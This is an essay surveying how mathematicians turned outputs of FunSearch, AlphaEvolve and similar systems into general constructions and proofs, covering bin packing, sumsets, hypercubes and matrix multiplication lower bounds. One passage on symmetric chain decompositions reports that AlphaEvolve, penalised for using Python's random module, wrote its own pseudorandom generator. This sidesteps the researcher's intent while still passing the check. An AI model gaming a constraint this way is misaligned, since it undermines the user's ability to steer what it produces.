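When both used an old bin, they mostly chose the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin where Worst Fit would have used an old one. Herrmann and Pallez then measured how much space Worst Fit would have left in those cases, and found that it was usually less than about 20 units. Their summary of c14 is as follows:

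- If the item fills a bin exactly, use that bin.
- Otherwise, if some old bin would have more than about 20 units left, use the emptiest.
- Otherwise, open a new bin.

This resembles c12's rule, for a similar reason. Only about 8% of the items in this distribution are smaller than 20, so a gap smaller than that is unlikely to be useful. However, the summary is only approximate. In the last row of the table, the bin with 70 units free would have 30 left after taking the item, but c14 still opens a new bin.

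The number 20 does not appear in c14's code. Herrmann and Pallez say that finding it took expertise in scheduling and several rounds of experiments, and they report only the successful ones. They could have studied the program the same way without seeing its code, so having the code helped them little here.

They had similar trouble with a program from Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), a 2024 system in which a language model describes each idea in words and writes the code for it. EoH's program for the Weibull sets is less opaque than c14 because it does not compare neighbouring bins, but its score combines an exponential, a square root and a bonus for bins with free space more than four times the item's size. The description lists ingredients such as a "utilisation ratio" and a "dynamic adjustment" but does not explain why the combination packs well.

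### A replacement with two parameters

Herrmann and Pallez concluded that the programs all work for the same reason: they either fill a bin almost completely or leave enough room for another item. They turned this into a family of rules with two thresholds, a and b. For an item of size s:

1. If the item fits into a bin with at most s + a units free, choose the fullest such bin.
2. Otherwise, look only at bins with at least s + b units free and choose one of them by a standard rule.
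3. If no bin already in use qualifies, open a new one.

The version called ab-FirstFit uses First Fit in the second step, and ab-WorstFit uses Worst Fit. The short version of c12 is ab-FirstFit with a = 7 and b = 22. The table shows the best settings Herrmann and Pallez found for the two original distributions, along with the average reduction in the number of bins.

| Sizes | Rule | a | b | Fewer bins than Best Fit | Fewer bins than FunSearch's program |
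|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20 to 100 | ab-FirstFit | 5 | 24 | 2.71% | 0.71% |
| Weibull | ab-WorstFit | 1 | 21 | 3.39% | 0.12% |

The gains over FunSearch's programs are small. For 500 items from the uniform distribution, which need a little over 200 bins, 0.71% is one or two bins. But the new rules are much simpler, and several other pairs of thresholds work about as well. All the experiments, including the search for good thresholds, take a few minutes on a laptop, whereas FunSearch's published results required a language model to write around a million programs.

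Herrmann and Pallez also tried other uniform and Weibull distributions and other bin capacities. In each case, the best version of their rule beat the standard rules and all the evolved programs they tested. On one Weibull distribution with larger items, c14 did so badly that its results would not fit on their graph.

The comparison favours the new rule, because Herrmann and Pallez chose a and b separately for each distribution and left the evolved programs unchanged. They acknowledge that their rule with fixed thresholds is as specialised as c12 or c14. Its advantage is that both thresholds have a clear meaning, so a user who knows the item sizes can guess sensible values and adjust them. They also call their choice of test distributions limited.

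The rule works well only when there are many items and few of them are small. If every item has size 20, for example, a bin of capacity 150 can hold seven. With a = 5 and b = 24, ab-FirstFit stops at six, because a seventh would leave a gap of 10. The remaining 30 units are kept free for a larger item, but there are none. Herrmann and Pallez calculate that sequences of small items can increase the number of bins by a factor of c/(c − b), where c is the capacity. Here that is 150/126, or about 1.19.

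### How FunSearch's programs do on other data

Romera-Paredes and colleagues had shown that c12 and c14 also work on sequences longer than the ones used to evolve them, but the distribution of item sizes stayed the same. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) ran a much broader test, comparing five evolved programs with five standard rules on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets.

Best Fit came first overall and was best on all but two of the datasets. c12 came second overall but was not the sole winner on any dataset. The five-step program for the OR sets won one dataset but came eighth overall. c14 was the worst of the ten methods on every dataset. On average it used 113% more bins than the lower bound, compared with 5.85% for Best Fit, so its bins were typically less than half full.

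The short rule for c12 suggests why it held up so well. Its thresholds are fixed numbers of units, and in several of these datasets a bin holds 10,000 units or more. Almost every item then leaves a gap of more than 21 units, so c12 makes practically the same choices as First Fit. Its good ranking may therefore come more from this similarity to First Fit than from anything FunSearch added.

Sim and colleagues also searched for sequences on which one method alone does best, this time with all sizes between 20 and 100. On the sequences where another method did best, the five-step program came within 1% of that method 28% of the time, c12 20% of the time and Best Fit 12% of the time. So the programs for the OR sets can handle unusual orders of items as long as the range of sizes is familiar. On the sequences that c14 did not win, it never came within 5% of the best method.

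Adjusting the numbers in the evolved programs did not help much. Sim and colleagues tuned them with irace, a standard parameter-tuning program, on new sequences from each program's original distribution. Tuning made c12 worse. On OR4, its excess rose from 2.47% to 5.16%, above Best Fit's 4.94%. irace had to choose ten thresholds, each between the previous one and 100, so one high early value pushes up all the later ones. This probably made good settings hard to find, which is a practical reason to prefer a rule with only two thresholds.

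Specialised rules can still be useful. Asta, Özcan and Parkes (2016) also evolved packing rules for particular distributions. In *CHAMP*, they argue that users often have items with typical sizes and want a rule that exploits those sizes. If the sizes change, a computer can create a new rule without an expert's help. Sim and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off, but want users to weigh the gain on one kind of data against the effort of finding the rule.

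### Whether anyone had studied the problem before

Herrmann and Pallez also question how much it means to beat Best Fit on these distributions. Best Fit ignores which item sizes are likely, while FunSearch evolved its programs on samples from the same distribution as the test data. A fairer comparison would be with a rule people had designed for that distribution, but Herrmann and Pallez found none.

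Romera-Paredes and colleagues had called the distributions "well-studied", but according to Herrmann and Pallez, earlier research on online packing with a known distribution dealt almost entirely with uniform sizes starting at zero. Herrmann and Pallez found nothing on uniform sizes with a positive minimum or on Weibull sizes. They suggest that researchers had not considered these cases important, or had solved them and thought the solution too simple to publish.

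Their search missed some relevant work. Özcan and Parkes (2011), in *Policy Matrix Evolution for Generation of Heuristics*, studied online packing with item sizes drawn uniformly from a range that starts above zero, for example 10 to 20 with a bin capacity of 40. They built a table with a score for every combination of item size and free space, and improved the scores with a genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly alters good candidates. As in FunSearch, each item goes into the bin with the highest score. The resulting tables clearly beat First Fit and Best Fit, and a run took about a minute.

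*Heuristic generation via parameter tuning for online bin packing* (2014) reports that irace could also find tables that beat the standard rules. Weibull-distributed item sizes were not new to online packing either, since Romera-Paredes and colleagues took the distribution's parameters from a 2021 paper on that subject.

This earlier work weakens the charge that nobody had studied such problems, but it makes FunSearch's result less novel. An automatic search had beaten Best Fit on similar distributions 12 years earlier, without a language model. Herrmann and Pallez are also partly right about the OR sets. Özcan and Parkes mention similar public collections but did not use them, because those collections were designed for packing with all the items known in advance.

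Comparing the programs with the tables also shows how far the claim about interpretability holds. Özcan and Parkes describe their best tables as "spiky" and complex, with no simple formula behind them. FunSearch's developers compared their programs with lists of numbers, and these tables are a good example of such lists. Such a table is far harder to understand than c12. The difference is smaller for c14, because Herrmann and Pallez learned most of what they know about it by watching its decisions, which they could also have done with a table.

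The 2023 paper claimed less about bin packing than Herrmann and Pallez imply. They object to the phrase "first discoveries made for established open problems", which refers to cap sets in the paper's abstract. For bin packing, the abstract claims only new rules that improve on widely used ones, and the tests support that for the two distributions. Herrmann and Pallez limit their conclusion to bin packing and do not dispute the cap set results.

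By October 2025, 744 papers had cited the FunSearch paper, and 91 of them mentioned bin packing. Herrmann and Pallez found none that had developed an idea from the packing programs. Their own study did, using the procedure FunSearch's developers had recommended, in which researchers examine a program and use what they notice to find something better. They concede that it may have helped to know in advance that a better rule than Best Fit existed. Kauers said something similar about the 47 multiplications for 4×4 matrices.

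## From one machine-found example to a general construction

Herrmann and Pallez replaced two evolved packing programs with one adjustable rule. For several other problems, mathematicians found constructions that work for infinitely many sizes, usually with a proof. Some started from the machine's output, while others used its record only as a target.

### Sums and differences of sets

The sumset U + U of a finite set U contains every sum of two numbers in U, including each number added to itself. The difference set U − U contains every difference between two numbers in U, again including each number with itself. For U = {0, 1, 3}, the sums are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the differences are the seven whole numbers from −3 to 3. Most sets have more differences than sums, because a + b equals b + a, while a − b and b − a differ unless a = b.

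In 2007 Katalin Gyarmati, François Hennecart and Imre Ruzsa asked how large this imbalance can become. They considered arbitrarily large sets A and B for which A + B has at most K times as many elements as A, for some fixed K. The question is how large an exponent θ can be if A − B always has at least |A + B|^θ elements, up to a constant factor. Mathematicians know that θ cannot exceed 4/3. The 2007 paper also showed that any finite set U of non-negative whole numbers containing 0 gives a lower bound:

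θ ≥ 1 + log(|U − U| / |U + U|) / log(2·max(U) + 1)

The set {0, 1, 3} gives 1 + log(7/6) / log 7, or about 1.079. A good set has many more differences than sums but no very large elements.

The best set in the 2007 paper gave 1.14465. In May 2025 AlphaEvolve found a set of 54,265 integers that gives 1.1584. Eight days after DeepMind's announcement, *Sums and Differences of Sets (Improvement over AlphaEvolve)* (Gerbicz, 2025) raised the bound to 1.173050 with a set of more than 10^43546 elements. No computer could list such a set, but a short description is enough to count its sums and differences.

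Gerbicz started from the 2007 construction, not from AlphaEvolve's integers. That construction takes every list of m non-negative whole numbers that add up to at most L and encodes it as a single integer. The encoding leaves room in every position for an entry as large as L, which makes the integers enormous. The entries average at most L/m, so most of that room goes unused.

Gerbicz therefore excluded lists with any entry above a limit B and used the entries as digits in base 2B + 1. Adding two lists gives digits from 0 to 2B, and subtracting them gives digits from −B to B. Either way, each position has 2B + 1 possible values, so different results never share a code. With m = 2 and L = B = 1, the lists are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their codes in base 3 are 0, 1 and 3, as in the example above.

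The sums correspond to all lists with entries up to 2B and a total of at most 2L, and a standard formula counts these lists. To count the differences, one fixes the number of positive entries and counts the positive and non-positive parts separately. The calculation then depends only on m, L and B, so the search has to choose three numbers instead of tens of thousands.

With L = 64, trying every m up to 128 and every B up to 7 took less than a second on one processor core. The best result, 1.162997, already beat AlphaEvolve's. In these small searches, B = 5 and m close to 5L/4 tended to work best. Gerbicz followed this pattern to L = 65,536 and m = 81,411, and confirmed the resulting bound in about 15 hours of exact arithmetic.

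In *Sums and differences of sets*, Zheng (2025) removed the need to choose a particular size by letting m and L grow together in a fixed ratio. The numbers of sums and differences then grow exponentially in m. Probability theory gives their growth rates by estimating how rarely m random digits have an unusually low total. The resulting bound depends on B and two ratios, and Zheng optimised the ratios numerically for each B from 3 to 10. B = 5 again gave the best bound, 1.173077.

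This gain of 0.000027 is consistent with Gerbicz's estimate that larger sets would add less than 0.0001. Sets of this kind can therefore add almost nothing more, and getting much closer to 4/3 will take a different idea. AlphaEvolve provided a record to beat, but Gerbicz's paper doesn't use any structure from the integers AlphaEvolve found.

### A bad case for Best Fit

In *The Art of Being Difficult*, Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026) used FunSearch to look for inputs on which standard algorithms perform badly. They then simplified the best programs it produced by hand and tried to prove results about them. They call this method Co-FunSearch.

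One target was the Best Fit rule for bin packing when an adversary chooses the item sizes but the items arrive in random order. The rule's score is the ratio of the average number of bins it uses to the smallest possible number. The worst known example had a ratio of 1.3, and an earlier proof shows that it never exceeds 1.7.

FunSearch started with three items of sizes 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and bins of capacity 1. Its best program lists seven items of size 0.114, five of size 0.08, one of 0.2 and one of 0.6, with a score of 1.4978. According to a comment in the code, the program made the small items by splitting an item of 0.8 into seven pieces and one of 0.4 into five. Before the split, the items of 0.8 and 0.2 filled one bin, and those of 0.6 and 0.4 filled another.

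The researchers noticed the repetition and reduced the program to one line with two parameters, a and b, that produces a items of size 1/a and b items of size 1/b. Each kind fills one bin exactly. Setting a = m and b = m + 1 and scaling the bin capacity from 1 to m(m + 1) makes the sizes whole numbers, with m items of size m + 1 and m + 1 items of size m.

For m = 3, the capacity is 12, and there are three items of size 4 and four of size 3. The best packing puts 4 + 4 + 4 in one bin and 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 in the other. The items total 24, so two bins are enough only if both are full. No mixture of 3s and 4s adds up to 12, so once Best Fit puts both sizes in one bin, it will need a third bin.

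There are 35 ways to arrange the three 4s among the seven positions. Best Fit keeps the sizes apart only if the first three items are equal. Three 4s fill the first bin, which leaves the second for the 3s. Three 3s leave a gap of 3, which is too small for a 4, so the gap remains until the last 3 arrives. The first three items are equal in 1 + 4 = 5 of the 35 arrangements, and Best Fit uses three bins in the other 30. The average is 20/7, or about 2.86 bins, for a ratio of 1.43.

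The same count works for other values of m.

| m | Capacity | Items | Arrangements that stay unmixed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | two of size 3, three of size 2 | 4 of 10 | 1.300 |
| 3 | 12 | three of size 4, four of size 3 | 5 of 35 | 1.429 |
| 4 | 20 | four of size 5, five of size 4 | 6 of 126 | 1.476 |
| 6 | 42 | six of size 7, seven of size 6 | 8 of 1,716 | 1.498 |

The smallest case already equals the earlier record. For every m, a bin containing items of both sizes cannot be exactly full, because m and m + 1 have no common factor. As m grows, the chance that Best Fit avoids mixing the two sizes approaches zero and the ratio approaches 1.5. The ratio cannot exceed 1.5 with these items, since Best Fit never uses a fourth bin.

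The result applies to the absolute ratio, which also counts inputs that fit into just two bins. When Nikoleit and colleagues looked for bad inputs that need many bins, FunSearch found nothing interpretable that improved on earlier work.

An ordinary local search, which makes small random changes to a list of sizes, scored 1.478, only slightly less than FunSearch. But its list contains thirteen irregular numbers, such as 0.003, 0.068, 0.306 and 0.540, with no visible pattern to extend. The repeated entries in FunSearch's program, by contrast, suggested a formula.

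### Bad cases for other algorithms

The same procedure gave new results for three other problems. In each row, a higher score means the algorithm or method does worse on the example.

| Problem | Best known before | Local search | FunSearch | After work by hand | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Fit in random order | 1.3 | 1.478 | 1.497 | 1.5 | proved |
| Knapsack lists | 2 | 1.93 | 647 | grows without limit | proved |
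| Nested clustering | 1 | 1.36 | 1.538 | 1.618 | proved |
| Gasoline problem | 2 | 2.11 | 3.05 | 4.65 | computed |

In the knapsack problem, every item has a weight and a profit. The Nemhauser–Ullmann algorithm adds items one at a time and keeps a list of the selections for which no other selection is both lighter and more profitable. Researchers wanted to know whether its running time is always bounded by a polynomial in the input size and the length of the final list. The answer would be no if an intermediate list could be vastly longer than the final one.

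FunSearch's program listed a jumble of items, which the researchers reduced to two repeated kinds and two single items. While trying to prove a result, they replaced some of these with items whose weight and profit are equal powers of two. Suppose there are large items with weight and profit 16, 32, 64 and so on, and many fillers with weight 4 and profit 3. Four fillers weigh 16 but have a total profit of only 12, so it is better to replace them with large items. Unless a selection already contains every large item, it can keep at most three fillers, but there are many ways to choose them. Adding one item with weight and profit 8 rules out most of these selections by reducing the limit to one filler, because two fillers weigh 8 but have a total profit of only 6.

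In the general construction, the ratio between the sizes of the two lists grows faster than any polynomial, which settles the question about running time. The program that scored FunSearch's candidates had a bug that made it underestimate the size of some lists, but the proof does not rely on those scores. Nikoleit and colleagues later found a separate construction in which the ratio grows exponentially.

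Nested clustering divides data into groups so that going from k + 1 groups to k merges two of them. FunSearch's best example had many points in 14 dimensions, and the researchers kept three kinds: the origin, a very heavy point away from it, and one point on the negative side of each axis. With one group fewer than there are points, the lowest-cost clustering joins the origin to the heavy point. With two groups, the lowest-cost clustering leaves the heavy point alone and groups the rest around the origin. A nested clustering cannot do both, so its cost must exceed the minimum at one of these levels, by a factor that approaches the golden ratio, 1.618, in high dimensions. The published proof counts one axis point too few at one step, but correcting this raises the cost, so the 1.618 bound still holds.

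The gasoline problem is to place fuel canisters around a circular route so that the tank needed to complete it is as small as possible. A generalised version has several kinds of fuel. According to a conjecture in two earlier theses, a certain algorithm's solution never requires a tank more than twice the smallest possible size. One of FunSearch's examples disproves this. It has 14 canisters, and the algorithm's solution requires a tank of 26 units when 12 are enough. Larger examples suggest that the ratio between the algorithm's tank size and the smallest possible one approaches 4, 6 and 8 for two, three and four kinds of fuel, but the researchers could not prove this.

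### Large hypercubes among permutations

*Bruhat Intervals That Are Large Hypercubes* (Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example of a machine's output leading to a theorem. Swapping two entries in a permutation of n numbers moves it up in the *Bruhat order* if the swap increases the number of pairs that are in the wrong order. An interval consists of all permutations between a lower permutation x and an upper one y. Some intervals have the structure of a hypercube, in which each permutation corresponds to one setting of d independent on-off switches. The question is how large d can be.

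Hypercubes found earlier had dimensions of about 1.5n. The researchers searched for hypercubes indirectly, by maximising the d-invariant, a number that a computer can quickly calculate from x and y. When the interval is a hypercube, the d-invariant equals its dimension. Working by hand, they had found pairs with a d-invariant of 2n − 4 for even n and 2n − 5 for odd n.

FunSearch soon matched this for odd n. A program evolved for n = 11 gave 17, and a second program, evolved from the first for n = 13, gave 21. The important difference was that the first program began one sequence of swaps at n/3 and the second began it at n/4, both rounded down. The researchers tried other starting points and found that 3 worked best for every n they tested, giving a value of 2n − 5.

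They then ran AlphaEvolve overnight and scored each program on all n from 10 to 50. It returned a long program whose constructions have a d-invariant that grows faster than any multiple of n. Much of the code had no effect, including a search routine that probably never ran and a choice among many recursive constructions that always ended with the same one. The researchers saw in the results that doubling n seemed to double the d-invariant and add n. This gives 12 for n = 8, 32 for n = 16 and 80 for n = 32, where the old construction gives 60.

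For powers of two, the working part of the code had a simple description. Number the positions from 0, write each number in binary and reverse its digits. When n = 8, position 3 is 011, which becomes 110, or 6. The lower permutation is

x = (0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7),

and y is the same list backwards. Ellenberg and colleagues had already found this pair for n = 8 but had not noticed the binary pattern until they saw a program that produced it for every length.

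The mathematicians still had to describe the permutations between x and y. They drew each permutation as n points in an n×n grid and cut the grid into equal rectangles, each with n cells and side lengths that are powers of two. A permutation is in the interval from x to y exactly when, for every such way of cutting the grid, each rectangle contains exactly one point.

Each rectangle of 2n cells, cut in the same way, contains two points. The pair either rises or falls from left to right, and this direction is one of the hypercube's switches. For n = 4, these rectangles are the left, right, lower and upper halves of the grid. In x = (0, 2, 1, 3), all four pairs rise. Swapping 0 and 1 gives (1, 2, 0, 3), in which only the lower pair falls.

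The researchers proved that swapping the two points in such a rectangle changes only that rectangle's switch and adds or removes exactly one wrongly ordered pair. They also proved that the switches determine the permutation, so the interval is a hypercube of dimension (n/2)·log₂ n. A hypercube of dimension d contains 2ᵈ permutations, and there are fewer than nⁿ permutations, so d must be less than n·log₂ n. The new construction's dimension is half this bound.

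Once they had the program, they needed only a few days to understand why it worked. The proof also extends to digits in other bases, where it gives other regular structures instead of hypercubes. Researchers already used these permutations to spread sample points evenly in numerical integration, but they do not seem to have noticed that the permutations form an interval.

### Constructions for every prime

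*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and includes similar attempts to find a general rule. In "generalizer mode", the evaluator scores a program on many problem sizes at once. Two of the problems concern points with d coordinates, each an integer modulo a prime p. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction. For every point x, a Nikodym set contains all the other points on some line through x. The aim in both problems is to make the set as small as possible.

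AlphaEvolve found an explicit construction of Kakeya sets in three dimensions with at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points when p leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. For p = 5, the bound is 53 of the 125 points. Another Google system, Deep Think, derived the formula and a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into a form that a computer can verify. The result improves only the smaller terms of an earlier bound.

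In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand. On closer inspection, they found that most of the construction matched one already in the literature.

People contributed more to the Nikodym result. AlphaEvolve's first construction in three dimensions was not the best possible, and it used complicated surfaces that Deep Think struggled to analyse. The researchers replaced them with simpler surfaces and some random choices, which gave a smaller set than any known before. In three dimensions, the new set leaves out about 2.44·p²·ln p of the p³ points. Terence Tao, who took part in the study, wrote a separate paper with the proof.

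### Setting up a search that can generalise

All these cases had a pattern that people could extend to new sizes, but the pattern did not always come from a short program. AlphaEvolve's hypercube program was long, and its users succeeded because they could separate the few essential lines from the rest. How they set up the search also affected whether a general pattern appeared.

Nikoleit and colleagues compared different starting programs for the Best Fit problem. A program that listed its numbers one by one mostly led to programs with other fixed numbers. A program that generated them in a loop started with a lower score but did better in the end. Starting from the best known example gave a high score at first but little progress afterwards.

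In the AlphaEvolve study, researchers looking for general constructions got better results by showing the system earlier solutions only for small sizes. They suggest that having less data encouraged more fundamental ideas.

Scoring over many sizes favours general programs, but it can also discard a good partial pattern. Early in the hypercube search, AlphaEvolve produced programs with the correct binary rule, but they did badly when n was not a power of two. Their average scores were therefore low, and they did not lead to the final program. Ellenberg and colleagues point out that the largest possible d-invariant never decreases as n grows. They could therefore have given each program credit for its best result at any smaller size, which would have rewarded the binary rule at once.

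### Results without a visible pattern

Other outputs improved on the best known values but gave no general rule. One problem in the AlphaEvolve study is to find how flat a function can become when it is combined with itself by an operation called convolution. A perfectly flat result would score 1. AlphaEvolve raised the best known score from about 0.902 to 0.961 with a function made of 50,000 steps. The steps are so irregular that the researchers found the function difficult to plot, and they propose using still more steps rather than a formula.

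In another problem, the aim is to slide n thin triangles over one another so that they cover as little total area as possible. For the individual values of n tested, AlphaEvolve found better arrangements than Uri Keich's construction, but they were irregular and did not repeat at smaller scales as his does. When the researchers asked for a readable program that works for every n, the resulting arrangements were worse than Keich's for large n. AlphaEvolve made progress only after they suggested his construction as a starting point.

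In *On the Number of Symmetric Chain Decompositions of the Minuscule Lattices*, Dorward (2026) looked for a pattern in many solutions instead of one. For two entries and a maximum of 2, the problem starts with six pairs: (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 2). The task is to divide them into chains in which each step adds 1 to a single entry, with every chain centred on the middle level. One chain must go from (0, 0) to (2, 2) through either (1, 1) or (2, 0), and the remaining pair forms a chain by itself, so there are two solutions. Whether solutions always exist for longer lists and larger entries has been open since 1980.

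Dorward asked AlphaEvolve to produce as many different solutions as possible. It found thousands for some sizes, using general matching methods and rules of thumb, but no consistent local rule for building them. When Dorward penalised programs for using Python's random-number module, hoping to get a fixed rule, AlphaEvolve wrote its own pseudorandom generator. However, the programs ran for at most two minutes with little computing power, so this is weak evidence that no simple rule exists.

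The counts led Dorward to conjecture that the number of solutions grows faster than exponentially, which remains unproved for lists of more than two entries. For pairs with entries up to n, Dorward proved by hand an exact formula conjectured in an earlier thesis. The middle level contains k pairs, where k is (n + 2)/2 rounded down, and each chain passes through exactly one of them. The order of these pairs by chain length determines the whole solution, and every order is possible, so there are 1 × 2 × … × k solutions.

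## Whether readable and checkable outputs keep search within human understanding

The mathematicians who studied AlphaEvolve's hypercube program could check it, read it and, after a few days, explain it. Cases like this support a hopeful argument about machines that search better than people do:

1. People can check each output exactly, so they do not have to trust the search that found it.
2. The output is short enough for people to read.
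3. People who can check and read an output can understand it and build on it.
4. So even if machines search better than any person, what they find stays within human understanding.

The third step runs together several kinds of knowledge that people can have separately:

- *Correctness.* The object has the claimed property. For a scheme, the Brent equations settle this.
- *Novelty and importance.* Nobody had found the object before, and it matters for a question people care about. This depends on the literature and on experts' judgement, not on a calculation.
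- *Reuse.* People can adapt the object or start a new search from it.
- *Explanation.* People know why the object works and can apply the reason to new cases.

Dumas and colleagues removed the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme without knowing why such a scheme exists. Correct results can also turn out to be old. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that the language model GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had only found existing papers that contained solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, labels one "open" if he does not know a solution.

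### Short programs and the objects they produce

FunSearch's developers describe its short programs as interpretable, which supports the second premise, and they found a symmetry by reading one. But Herrmann and Pallez could not tell from c14's three lines why it packs well.

Later systems produce longer programs. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, FunSearch evolves a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines. In the study's usual "search mode", each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to search for an object better than the best so far, rather than building one directly. The final result often comes from a chain of such programs, each suited to a different stage of the search.

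The researchers chose this mode for speed. Calling a language model takes far longer than scoring a candidate, so they have each call produce a program that tries millions of candidates. They acknowledge that this can make the search harder to interpret, but point out that people can still study the final object. One such object led Terence Tao to write a further paper.

The study also suggests that people could understand many of AlphaEvolve's outputs because the outputs combined standard ideas that experts already knew. The system did best on constructions "already within reach of current mathematics", where the difficulty was finding the right combination of those ideas. The researchers think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. These cases are therefore weak evidence about whether people could understand the outputs of a system that goes beyond standard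 ideas.

Dean and Naibo are cautious for a different reason. A generate-and-test search can confirm that an object such as a large cap set exists, but no program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether the usual axioms prove it. They therefore argue that successes like FunSearch's do not make open questions easy in general. On this view, the outputs are easy to check because of the kind of question people asked, not because people can follow how the machine works.

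Formal proofs make exact checking possible for many more questions. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs, even when the theorem covers infinitely many cases. The first premise therefore holds for any theorem with a Lean proof, but the second may not, because such a proof can be far too long to read.

### Tens of thousands of schemes with 23 multiplications

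Schemes for multiplying 3×3 matrices satisfy the first two premises about as well as any output could. A computer can check a scheme almost instantly, and each one fits on a page. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3x3 Matrices* (Perminov, November 2026) catalogues 62,029 schemes that each use 23 multiplications.

The catalogue contains one scheme for each *rank pattern*, the list of ranks of the three coefficient matrices in every term. In Laderman's scheme, for example, all three matrices have rank 1 in 13 of the terms and rank 2 in four. The other six terms each have one matrix of rank 3 and two of rank 1. A change of basis cannot alter the pattern, so it cannot turn one scheme in the catalogue into another.

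The 17,376 schemes that Heule and colleagues collected have only 387 patterns. To combine the two collections without counting any scheme twice, Perminov leaves out the 771 catalogue entries whose patterns also occur in earlier collections. This gives at least 62,029 − 771 + 17,376 = 78,634 essentially different schemes.

The catalogue does not explain why nobody has found a scheme with 22 multiplications. Perminov does explain why there are so many patterns among schemes with 23. A few kinds of term occur in almost every scheme, but the number of terms of each kind varies almost independently.

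The number of known schemes also doesn't show whether one with fewer multiplications exists. For 2×2 matrices, every scheme with seven multiplications is a version of Strassen's, and seven is the minimum. For 3×3 matrices, there are tens of thousands of different schemes with 23 multiplications, and 23 is also the minimum if the coefficients are whole numbers, which follows from a separate proof in *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (Tomar, 2026).

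Exact checks are useful only if someone runs them, even when they take a fraction of a second. Tomar also tested 64,159 files of 3×3 schemes that Kauers had made available and found that 1,920 were not correct mod 2. Changing one factor in one term was enough to repair each of them.

### A proof that nobody can read through

Until 2026, mathematicians had ruled out only schemes with 18 or fewer multiplications for 3×3 matrices. Tomar's proof rules out schemes with 22 multiplications when the coefficients are taken mod 2, and therefore also when they are whole numbers. It does not cover schemes that use ½. For those, Perminov gives the minimum as 21, 22 or 23, based on another proof from October 2026.

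The first steps of Tomar's argument are easy to follow. If every entry of A except a₁₁ is zero, the result still contains a₁₁b₁₁, a₁₁b₁₂ and a₁₁b₁₃, which take three multiplications. So at least three products in any scheme must use a₁₁.

Suppose A has the number t in all three diagonal positions and zeros elsewhere. The result is t times each of the nine entries of B, which takes nine multiplications. Mod 2, a product that uses an even number of diagonal entries becomes zero because the t's cancel. So at least nine products must use an odd number of diagonal entries.

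Tomar combined millions of conditions of this general kind. A computer then listed all 75,327,600 sets of 22 first factors that meet them, counting sets related by a symmetry as one. For each set, it searched exhaustively for second and third factors that would complete the scheme, and found none.

A reader can understand this method but will not find a common reason why all 75 million sets fail. The search records came to about 13 terabytes, and Tomar deleted almost all of them after Lean checked them. A second version of the proof relies only on Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs. It took about 530,000 hours of processor time, or 60 years on a single processor.

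The second version matters because the first also relies on compiled code for speed. In a small test with an outdated compiled file, Tomar got Lean to accept a proof of a false statement. Tomar guarded against this error in the first version, and the second avoids it.

Lean can also let people check a proof without reading all of it. Earlier in the same month, Rudich and Rousseau (2026) proved in *Lower Bound of 22 for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication over the Integers* that 21 multiplications are not enough. Their proof has about a million lines. They designed the 1,000 lines that define the problem and state the theorem, and AI agents wrote the rest, which no human needs to audit. Someone who reads those 1,000 lines and runs Lean can be confident that the theorem is true without learning why.

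Machine-found proofs can also explain why a result is true. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Proof of the Lower Bound 21 for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication*, show that 20 multiplications are not enough mod 2. Qiushi Engine, an autonomous research system at Zhejiang University, developed the argument. It first shows that three of the 20 first factors would have to be invertible, and then that at most one can be. The first part depends on computer-checked bounds, but people can reuse the idea behind the contradiction. Tomar sharpened it to exclude some cases with 22 multiplications, although most cases still required exhaustive search.

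Philosophers have debated such proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases in their proof that four colours are enough to colour any map. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians must be able to survey a proof, meaning go through it themselves, and that relying on a computer brings experimental evidence into mathematics. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that mathematicians had long relied on calculations in the same way. Dean and Naibo give the well-known example of Édouard Lucas, who showed by hand in 1876 that a certain 39-digit number is prime.

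Lean addresses part of Tymoczko's objection, because readers have to trust only one small program that many people have examined. But it doesn't make the proof surveyable. Nobody will go through 75 million cases, and checking them by computer does not show what they have in common.

### How much depends on the people who set up the search

People might still keep control of machine search without following every step, because they decide what it looks for and how. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found evidence that these decisions matter more than the search method. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper.

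The first simple method asks a language model for many programs independently and keeps the best one. The second works in rounds and shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, whatever their scores. With a budget of $20 per problem, the first method did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the second did so on six. ShinkaEvolve's elaborate selection of programs therefore gave no clear advantage, though the exact counts are uncertain because Gideoni and colleagues ran it only once per problem.

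How people formulated a problem could make a larger difference. One problem is to lower the best known value of a constant in an inequality about functions and their Fourier transforms. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods lowered it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered more functions and could optimise them more easily, and ShinkaEvolve and the simple methods all reached 0.3482. The new formulation lowered the value by a further 0.0039, about twenty times as much as search had under the old one.

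Hints also helped. ShinkaEvolve matched its best earlier packing of 26 circles in a square in all three runs with expert advice in the prompt, but in only one of three without it. In the AlphaEvolve study, the researchers at first gave no hint about how small a two-dimensional Nikodym set could be, and the results fell well short of the best known. When they gave AlphaEvolve the achievable size, it soon found much smaller sets and eventually matched that size.

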